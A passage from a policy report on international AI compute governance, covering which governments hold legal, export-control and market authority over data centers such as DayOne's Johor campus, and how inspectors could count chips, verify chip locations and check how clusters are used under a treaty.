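Hawkins and colleagues don't claim that one level is always right. A government worried about losing service in a crisis might care most about territory, while one worried about foreign data requests should look at the provider. ITPro quotes the paper's strictest test, which requires data centers to be on home soil and run by a domestic company. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass it. However, the census covers only nine providers, so a country with a strong local cloud company could fail because it left that company out.

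A count of regions ignores their size, so Richardson and colleagues weighted data centers by investment. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, followed up with ordinary searches, and checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They then recorded who ran each data center or provided cloud services from it.

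| Operator | All projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of the total by value, because they tend to run the larger ones. The paper reports that foreign companies operate projects worth about 53% of the total, but this seems slightly too high because it counts all Chinese operators as foreign, although most of their 5% share is inside China. Excluding the Chinese-run projects in China gives about 49%.

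To estimate Washington's total reach, the authors added the 54% of world capacity on American soil to the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Using the 56% for AI projects gives about 80%. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, giant facilities run by companies such as Amazon and Google and used for much besides AI. Epoch AI's chip records put 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China. If American companies run none of the compute in China and 56% of the other 18%, then about 82% of AI compute is either in the United States or run by American companies elsewhere. The two estimates are fairly close, but both rely on the same uncertain figure for American operators abroad.

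More than a third of the investment has no identified operator. If all of those operators were American, the American share would rise from 48% to 84%. The study also underrepresents China, includes planned projects that may never open, and treats a dollar of investment as buying the same compute everywhere. Its data end in 2024, before much of the growth in Malaysia and the Gulf. The study is good evidence that location alone badly understates American legal reach, but it can't show that the United States could inspect four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Legal authority over an operator may give a government access to only a few business records.

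### Control of chip exports

American companies had some role in 93% of the AI investment that Richardson and colleagues found, and every AI project whose chips are publicly known used American-designed ones. A country that avoids American operators will therefore often still depend on American export decisions.

US export law covers advanced AI chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because the designs and manufacturing tools include American technology. The Commerce Department can make a license depend on who will own the chips, where they will be installed, how the owner will guard them and who may use them remotely. It can also ask for reports or inspections, including checks that the chips are still where the buyer said. Buyers accept these conditions to get the chips. After delivery, the department can still threaten penalties and withhold the next shipment, but withholding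 chips matters much less to a company that has all it needs than to one that plans to expand.

The most ambitious attempt to use this power over siting was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners faced few limits. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Everyone else, including Malaysia, India and the Gulf states, could import a limited amount by one of three main routes:

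- A default allowance for each country of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027.
- "National" approval for a trusted company, which could install up to about 320,000 in one country by the end of 2027.
- "Universal" approval for a company based in the United States or a partner country. It could put no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one country of the middle group, and had to keep at least 75% in the United States and the partner countries. An American company also had to keep at least half at home.

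Under these rules, an American cloud company with a million H100e could have placed at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia. Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne Nusajaya is 584,000 H100e. A single American owner would have needed more than eight million H100e, about half of the world's AI compute, to put that many there. Several owners could have shared the campus, but the rules would still have made a campus this size very difficult to build.

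The framework also required licenses to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have let the US government regulate both the chips in a foreign data center and the models a developer could store there.

The US AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That same week, President Trump announced agreements to build large AI campuses in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The US government had moved from a published formula to negotiating with one government at a time. These negotiations can produce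 stricter security terms than a general rule would, but outsiders can't easily check the terms because US law treats license applications as confidential.

The older controls survived the withdrawal. Rules from October 2023 require a license to send advanced chips to China and certain other countries. They also cover buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by having chips delivered to Malaysia. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering some sales to China case by case, with conditions attached. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, a February 2026 guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes requirements meant to stop parties tied to foreign militaries from using exported chips remotely. People in industry and government disagree about whether the terms are too weak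 or so strict that they prevent sales. The firm also warns that the controls remain despite the administration's drive to sell American AI abroad.

Renting is the largest gap in these rules. If a non-Chinese company owns the chips and rents them to a Chinese customer, no chip has gone to a Chinese buyer. Under guidance from May 2025, providers may still need a license if they know a customer will train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the guidance generally doesn't cover ordinary commercial rentals. The rules had three major changes between January 2025 and January 2026, so anyone judging a site in late 2026 needs to check the current regulations and, where possible, the license for that site's chips.

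Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that the company had to switch the models off for users worldwide. Because Anthropic is an American company and controlled the service, it could carry out the order from its own offices wherever the servers stood. The US government didn't need access to a foreign site or help from a host government.

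The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a service without controlling the territory where it runs. It is weaker evidence about verification, because officials don't learn what else a cluster is doing by switching off a model. The same order would not have worked on a Chinese developer with its own chips and no American business to lose. Axon, a consultancy addressing Middle Eastern governments, concludes that countries should diversify their suppliers. A host government could not have kept the two models available by having a data center on its own soil.

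### The market where a model is sold

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, regardless of where the company is based or trained the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations as in force. The law presumes that models above this threshold pose "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. A US order requiring reports at 10^26 operations is no longer in force. Recent frontier runs use around 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, so the Act covers models from the largest clusters if their developers sell them in Europe.

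A developer above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. It must also document how much computation the training took and how long it lasted, and protect the model's physical infrastructure against cyberattack. European law can therefore require a company to secure a site in Texas or Johor.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, 2026). These powers are a serious threat to a company with large European sales. But Commission staff can't enter a campus abroad without the host's permission, so they have to judge the training from the developer's documents and the model itself. That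 evidence can reveal a careless or inconsistent account, but a developer that secretly ran a second training job on the same chips would have no reason to mention it.

Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to release a new multimodal model there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. A model that a developer never sells is even harder to regulate, because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. Ansari cites legal work which finds that the Act still covers systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but how regulators would apply that in practice is undeveloped. The computation threshold also does not count inference, so a developer could stay below it and gain capability by running a smaller model for longer. European authority is therefore much more useful for checking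 products than for finding out everything a cluster has done.

### One campus in Johor under all four

DayOne Nusajaya, where Epoch AI could not identify the owner of the chips, shows how quickly these powers can split between governments.

Malaysia has the clearest authority. It controls the land and the border, and the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, supplies power under a scheme created by Malaysia's Energy Commission. DayOne (2026) announced its latest energy contracts at a ceremony with the prime minister. The government could make disclosure a condition of the next permit or power contract. In July 2025 Malaysia also began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. That rule should help show whether chips leave the country, but it does not cover what they compute in Malaysia.

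The operator's nationality is less straightforward. DayOne is headquartered in Singapore, so Singaporean authorities can give it orders. It began in 2022 as the international arm of Shanghai-based GDS. GDS now owns 19.4% and is the third-largest shareholder, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*. A minority stake gives Beijing less influence than full ownership would, but Chinese authorities don't always accept that a company has left China. Semafor's *Global data center operator DayOne weighs IPO in Singapore, NY* mentions their crackdown on Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. DayOne's investors did not expect similar action against its share listing.

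DayOne probably can't say much about the computing done at its sites. Yang (2026), in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, explains that the company rents out space, power and cooling, and that customers install their own servers. An order to DayOne might produce leases, visitor logs and electricity readings, but to learn about training runs, a government would have to reach the customers.

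DayOne's prospectus for a Nasdaq listing describes its largest customer, which it doesn't name, as a technology company with a leading short-video platform. That customer supplied 69.2% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The Information identified it as ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, and Yang reports that the American company Oracle came second with about 15%. These percentages cover DayOne's whole business, most of which is in Malaysia. DayOne has ten customers in Johor, and the percentages don't show who occupies a particular building at Nusajaya.

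If Oracle owns the servers in a building, US investigators can use the CLOUD Act to seek data from the company, but if ByteDance owns them, China has more legal authority over them. Richardson and colleagues' method treats both companies as operators by default, so the same building could count as American, Chinese or "other foreign", depending on which company the researchers chose. Singapore's claim through DayOne would be the same whichever company owned the servers.

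Ownership matters for export control too. A company with a Chinese parent would have needed an American license to buy advanced Nvidia chips for use in Malaysia. Under the rules that remained after the Diffusion framework, an American or Malaysian company could generally have bought them without a license and then rented them to ByteDance, so the size of the campus is not evidence of a violation. DayOne discloses in its prospectus that the US Department of War has designated two of its existing customers as "Chinese military companies", but does not name them or give their share of revenue. It also warns investors that new sanctions or export controls on customers or suppliers could hurt its business, which suggests that it takes American leverage seriously even over a building in Malaysia.

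The EU's authority depends on what the customers do with the servers. If one of them trained a large general-purpose model in Johor and sold it in the EU, the Commission could demand documents about the training. If the servers are only used to recommend videos, the rules for general-purpose models might not apply. Yang reports that ByteDance has booked 838 megawatts across Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses. If that is right, frontier training is less likely but still possible.

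DayOne disclosed its customer concentration and the two designated companies because it wanted to sell shares in New York. Securities law, though not usually used to govern AI, gave outsiders information here that satellite images could not. Its use for inspection is limited because a company that doesn't need American investors can avoid it.

### Why home governments worry and host governments build anyway

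The powers that make a host state useful for verification also make it a risk to the developer. Brookings warns that foreign governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. This applies even to allies, because their intelligence laws and rules on keeping data in the country may not match American interests. An inspector who can demand records of a training run might also learn trade secrets or find a way to access the model weights. A developer therefore has reason to ask who will see the records and to resist broad access, even when it has nothing to hide.

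The same paper's argument about dependency is more speculative. If the American AI industry came to rely on campuses abroad, host governments could use that reliance in a trade dispute or a crisis, and moving would be slow and expensive. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but accepts that data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. The paper also warns that the United States might take on commitments to defend the sites. Google, a major data center builder, funds the project through its charitable arm, Google.org, though Brookings says the views are the authors' own.

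Most AI compute is in the United States, so no foreign host has that kind of leverage over the whole industry today. One company could be much more exposed, especially if its newest and largest cluster were abroad. But a host that closed an American-owned campus would lose tax revenue and put its own chip supply at risk. It would have more bargaining power if it had other chip suppliers, or if the campus already held all the chips its owner needed.

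Governments have several reasons to want these sites despite the complications. In a statement that DayOne published, Malaysia's trade minister welcomed the Nusajaya campus as a source of skilled jobs and opportunities for small businesses. Hawkins and colleagues argue that domestic data centers can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but that they also use energy, water and land. Many customers also want to depend less on foreign providers. SiliconANGLE cites a November 2025 Gartner survey of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe, in which 61% planned to shift toward local cloud companies because of geopolitics. Nobody yet knows how many will pay more or accept less capacity to carry out that plan.

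Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes four tiers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, with different standards for European ownership and location. The aim is to match the degree of control to the sensitivity of the work, keeping non-European providers out of the most sensitive work without banning them everywhere. This makes more sense than treating any building on European soil as sovereign, because an American-owned data center in France may be adequate for a university's experiments but not for military records.

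Full independence would be far more expensive. A February 2026 Brookings report on AI sovereignty finds potential choke points from minerals and energy to chips, networks and skilled workers. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means finding the worst dependencies, using several suppliers and making it easy to switch. The World Bank treats compute as something countries can readily buy from abroad, and advises governments to weigh the costs before promoting domestic data centers. For a country that mainly wants access to AI services, contracts with several foreign providers may be more useful than a single expensive campus at home.

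A country that wants to regulate frontier training has a stronger reason to host it, because physical entry is the one power it can't get through foreign contracts. But it needs to negotiate before construction, while the developer still needs a permit, a power connection and often an export license. At that stage, the host and supplier governments can both insist on inspection rights and rules for handling what inspectors learn. Once the campus is running, an operator that hasn't promised such access can refuse it and leave the governments to seek it in court.

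## Checking what a declared site holds

Once a government has declared a site and agreed to inspections, inspectors confirm that the site matches the declaration, count its chips, make sure the chips stay there, and check how the operator uses them. Each check relies on the ones before it. A complete record of what 400,000 chips did last year proves little if the buildings hold 450,000. The host state also has to allow more at each step, starting with visas for a few visitors and ending with foreign devices attached to the cluster's internal network.

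### Confirming the site and counting the chips

Inspectors can do much of the first job before they travel. A declaration would list the site's buildings, power supply and owners, and inspectors can check much of that against satellite images and permits. At the site, they walk through the buildings with the floor plans, look for rooms that the plans omit, and trace the power lines and data cables that cross the fence. The host has to admit them to the country and the campus, preferably at short notice, and make the operator hand over its plans and electricity records.

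A host will find these checks easier to allow in a business park than on a military base. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, advises states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. A government can easily follow that advice when it chooses the land, but can hardly do so once the campus is running.

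MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests counting chips during visits like those under START, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.) Inspectors would also examine the chips for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras. States could start almost immediately, because none of this needs new technology.

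Inspectors could check even the largest sites by walking the aisles to count the racks and opening a random sample. One Abilene building holds about 50,000 chips in about 700 racks of 72, and the whole campus has about 5,600 racks. If 1% of the campus's racks held something other than the declared hardware, inspectors who opened 290 racks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. If only six racks did, inspectors would need to open about 2,200 for the same chance, but six racks hold only 432 chips, too few to matter much for frontier training.

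Inspectors who open a rack also learn which chips it holds, which outside observers usually have to guess. They can then compare the serial numbers with a registry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a registry that would record each chip's identifier, buyer and expected location. If the same serial number turned up at two sites, inspectors would know that someone had moved hardware between visits or forged a label.

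The host has to grant inspectors access to the computer halls and the right to open equipment, and it may have to bind several companies to those terms. At DayOne's campus in Johor, customers install their own servers, so DayOne's agreement alone might let inspectors enter the building without allowing them to open the racks.

### Making sure the chips stay

A count is accurate only on the day of the visit. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg recently found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, which supplied the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. An inspector checking the delivery in Malaysia could have found no problem.

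The low-tech option is to leave cameras at the site. Scher and Thiergart would use them mainly to confirm that declared chips do not leave the building. The host has to let foreign cameras stay in place between visits, run continuously and send their pictures abroad. The operator will want them pointed at doors and loading docks, and away from screens.

The alternative is to have each chip show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the idea with a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The check has three steps:

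1. A "landmark" server, in a place the verifier knows and trusts, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

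A chip that replies within one millisecond is no more than 100 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Singapore itself, in Johor or on a nearby Indonesian island. It could not be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away, because a signal would need at least 38 milliseconds to go there and back. With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

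Delay-based methods are much less precise than satellite navigation. IAPS puts the precision of GPS at about 3 to 100 meters and that of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km. But GPS reception is poor inside a data center, and someone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. Faking a short delay is harder. An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

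In practice, operators can get around this. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so verifiers who want a tighter estimate assume a speed well below 200 km per millisecond. IAPS warns that an operator with a private fiber line can exceed the assumed speed and make a distant chip look close. Radio links are about 50% faster than fiber, so a cautious verifier would draw the one-millisecond circle at 150 km. A more serious problem is theft of the secret key, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security issue because anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the landmark and have that device answer for the chip.

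Even a genuine reply proves only that a particular chip was somewhere inside the circle at that moment. A circle with a radius of 100 km is about as large as Belgium. That is precise enough to tell an export official whether a chip has gone to China, but not to tell a treaty inspector whether it is in the declared building or in a secret one 40 km away. The reply also does not show what the chip is computing or who is renting it, and a disconnected chip sends no reply. IAPS therefore separates the anti-smuggling problem, which it considers ready for a practical solution, from locating chips in general, which still has unresolved difficulties.

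In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system for checking chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimate left out the tamper-resistant hardware needed against a hostile state, and it is now mainly of historical interest because Nvidia has built its own location software. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, accepts that software alone is easier to fool. But it argues that software would still deter large smugglers, who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once.

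The host has to let chips communicate with a server outside the data center, and for a precise check it has to accept a trusted server, or landmark, nearby. A landmark in Singapore can help show that chips in Johor are not in China, and this requires no equipment to be installed in Malaysia. A landmark outside China could do little to locate a chip within China, so a precise check there would need landmarks in China that both sides trusted.

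### Location rules and software in late 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

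Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three in the final defense bill. As of December 4, the act was not law because Congress still had to pass the whole bill. It probably will, since a defense bill has passed every year for half a century.

The act allows methods other than signal delay. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists three ways to comply: site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and chips that signal their position when they connect. In September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that signaling was the cheapest. It is also the hardest to evade. But the government could learn only where a chip is, and could not switch it off.

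The act's coverage of frontier training is narrow because it applies to exports, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. It also would not cover Huawei's chips at Horinger.

Until recently, people disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could make tracking work. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

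On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to show the US Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there.

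According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server collects operating data and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. The data include power use, temperature and network delay, and are signed with a digital certificate that Nvidia puts in the chip at the factory, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains. Measuring network delay suggests a method like the one IAPS proposed, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will establish location in an audit, or when the requirement will start. Nvidia also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

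Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about as many as two of the eight buildings in Abilene hold. That shows the software works on a large fleet when customers cooperate. Nobody has published evidence of how it performs against an owner who is trying to cheat.

The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* describes a plan by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to go further by building monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centers. The system would give a continuous view of how the American chips inside are used. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented". G42 hopes partners in Pax Silica, a US-led technology initiative, will adopt it too. So far this is a company's promise about equipment it will install in its own buildings. To judge it, a distrustful government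 would want to know who controls the monitoring system and whether outsiders are allowed to test it by trying to defeat it.

Opponents of tracking fear that it could bring other features with it, such as backdoors. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, and Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned the company against tracking features and possible backdoors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether controls built into chips would erode global trust in American technology.

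The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written to promote the bill, answers that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. A signal-delay check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about what it computes. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Sites with no outside connection could use on-site audits instead.

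These are good answers for a check that collects only location. But Fleet Intelligence collects more than that, and the Action Fund itself mentions that power data could reveal when a company is training a model. Foster also plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a license before it could operate. A foreign buyer could reasonably regard that requirement as a kill switch and be wary of the location check because it might lead there.

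Host governments have a separate complaint about sovereignty. Malaysia's trade minister has had to urge Nvidia to disclose which companies are buying its chips, while the new software will let Nvidia and American auditors see where many of those chips are. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at an American server company, who worries about "vilifying an entire region" but will adopt the software if it gets his customers their chips. Many host governments will probably accept the software for the same reason. They would have less to object to if their own officials received the same data.

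### Checking how the chips are used

Baker and colleagues divide the last task into three questions: whether the declared jobs ran as the operator described, whether the resulting models pass any tests the rules require, and whether the chips did anything else. They propose six layers of evidence, each meant to be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it could establish | What the host and operator must allow | Readiness |
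|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, data and model a chip ran | Chips that both sides have vetted, which may mean replacing existing ones | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared job | Foreign devices on the internal network | Needs development, though some versions could be added to existing chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Sensors on site and re-runs of selected jobs on trusted computers | Needs development |
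| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff know about | Legal protection and a confidential channel | Ready |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Private conversations with inspectors | Ready |
| National intelligence | Whatever a state can find out for itself | No permission | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

At a large site, the hardest of the three questions is whether the chips did anything else. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that verified jobs used and check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. At 40% of its peak speed, the Abilene campus could complete a frontier-sized run of 10^26 operations in a day and a half, or about 250 such runs in a year. If verified jobs accounted for 99% of the year's computing, the rest would still be enough for two secret runs. Inspectors would have to account for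 about 99.6% to rule out even one.

Verifiers also have to know that the log is true. They can pick a few declared jobs at random and rerun part of each. For a training run, that might mean starting from one checkpoint, using the declared code and data, and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint. An operator who invented a job to hide another would need the invented job to pass this test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

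Another approach is to infer the type of work from physical signals. Training has a characteristic pattern of power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but those results come from cooperative settings. Researchers have not systematically tested cases where an operator disguises training as other work, and no published study gives the false alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Treaty inspectors could use such signals to decide where to look, but the signals would be weak evidence for an accusation.

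If an owner says a site only serves users, inspectors can make large training runs there impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry a chatbot's words but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the cabling, but they would never need to see the code. An owner who wanted to keep the option of training would refuse this arrangement, so a refusal would be some evidence of that intent.

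Better hardware would make all of this less intrusive, but researchers disagree somewhat about when it will arrive. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one type of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the methods that need research and lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have it. The delay does not show that the earlier forecast was wrong, since it assumed that someone would do the work, but a government negotiating in 2027 should not count on such hardware.

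Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect tampering afterward, the standard nuclear inspectors use for their seals.

Until then, people have to provide much of the evidence. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, so the access a host permits matters more today than it may in ten years. Employees can also provide evidence. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, passed by the Senate in May 2026 and sent to the House, that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. A similar program for forbidden training runs would work best where many employees know about a run and the state cannot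 easily silence them. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing and interviews are unreliable if the accomplices are few, loyal or good at lying. Both also require the host to let its citizens speak to foreigners about secret work without punishment, which some governments may find harder to accept than a power meter.

### A data center that both sides verify

Re-running a job requires the developer's code, training data and weights. The developer will not give these to a rival's inspectors, who in turn would not trust a result from a computer that the developer controls. Harack and colleagues propose a separate data center that both sides have examined and neither can secretly alter. Verification devices at the ordinary sites would record what the chips did, and the shared center would check the records and reveal only whether they were consistent with the rules.

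They judge that rules on data center computing are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort, even assuming that training can be spread over many small sites and that states will use AI for secret work. Scher and Thiergart are less confident and say that computers both sides trust would be hard to achieve. The main disagreement is over whether two hostile states could ever be sure that a complicated machine contains no hidden access for the other.

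The center could be small. To re-run 1% of the work of a campus like Abilene, inspectors would need roughly 4,000 of the same chips in 56 racks, with about 8 megawatts of IT power. Two governments could guard 56 racks around the clock and examine them far more thoroughly than 5,600.

Harack and colleagues discuss putting the center in a neutral location, which would keep either rival from seizing it or expelling the other's staff. But the developer would have to send its most valuable secrets to a third country, whose government would gain the powers of a host state.

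The center could instead be built on the inspected campus, inside a fence that both sides guard. The weights would never cross a border, and each state could host a center on the same terms. The host could still shut out the foreign guards in a crisis, but everyone would notice, and the other state could respond by closing its own center. For two rivals with large clusters at home, a center in each country therefore seems more realistic than one neutral center. A neutral center makes more sense when many smaller countries need checks and cannot each build one.

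### Who should do the inspecting

Arms control offers three well-tested models. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) compares them using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| Model | Who inspects | What it looked like | Closest match for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | The two parties inspect each other | About 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, with Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah | A few large sites in two rival states |
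| OPCW, for chemical weapons | About 100 international civil servants | Inspections that include commercial industry | Privately owned sites in many countries |
| IAEA, for nuclear material | Staff of an international agency | About 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, with cameras and seals | Continuous monitoring in many countries |

Negotiators have mostly chosen inspectors according to the number of parties to a treaty. States inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. These figures show what states were willing to sign, not which inspectors caught more cheating.

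The INF Treaty is the best precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. Like missile factories, the largest training campuses are big, fixed and few, and each government would accept resident inspectors from the other in return for placing its own there. Inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk watched every truck that left the gate. Inspectors at a data center could monitor chips in the same way, but a trained model can be sent out over a cable, so the agreement would also need checks on how the chips are used.

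Bilateral agreements are also the source of all ten clauses in the database against interfering with each side's satellites and other "national technical means" of observation, and of all seven bans on concealment. An AI treaty could include both kinds of clause, for instance by forbidding an operator to hide its cooling equipment.

The INF model works badly for sites in many countries. If dozens of states each had the right to inspect all the others, nobody could coordinate the visits, and hosts could dismiss unwelcome findings as political. Malaysia would probably find it easier to admit an international team to Johor than American or Chinese officials, especially when companies from both countries may be using the campus. An international institution can also run permanent equipment, and in the database institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states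 inspecting each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organization rather than giving the job to the IAEA. They would model it on the OPCW because of the OPCW's experience with industry. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud records, inspect the largest sites routinely, and inspect others when something looked wrong.

Staffing an inspectorate would be difficult because OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also go out of date faster than those for chemical inspections, since procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemicals but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. And because a GPU cluster has many lawful uses, inspectors would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical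 inspector can test for a banned substance.

The Uppsala study's most unusual proposal is to have abnormal computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. Under older treaties a state had to accuse another, and states rarely did so when the suspect had a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would help smaller countries that cannot risk accusing a great power, but relying on one requires knowing how often it would raise a false alarm, and nobody has yet published that rate for power use. Until someone does, routine visits on a fixed schedule would be easier to defend to a host that has done nothing wrong.

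## How far one training run can be spread across sites

An inspection of one campus may cover only part of a training run, because a developer can split the run between sites. Google did this with a frontier model in 2023, and Microsoft has since linked two campuses about 1,100 km apart so that they can share training runs. How far apart the sites can be depends mostly on how often they exchange data and how much they send each time.

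Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose calling a run distributed when one developer coordinates it across several distant sites, and decentralized when many independent parties contribute computers and nobody is in charge. Epoch AI calls both kinds "decentralized". OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in a distributed run. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained on computers on different continents, is an example of decentralized training, although no project had fully removed central coordination by 2025.

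### Why training has favored one location

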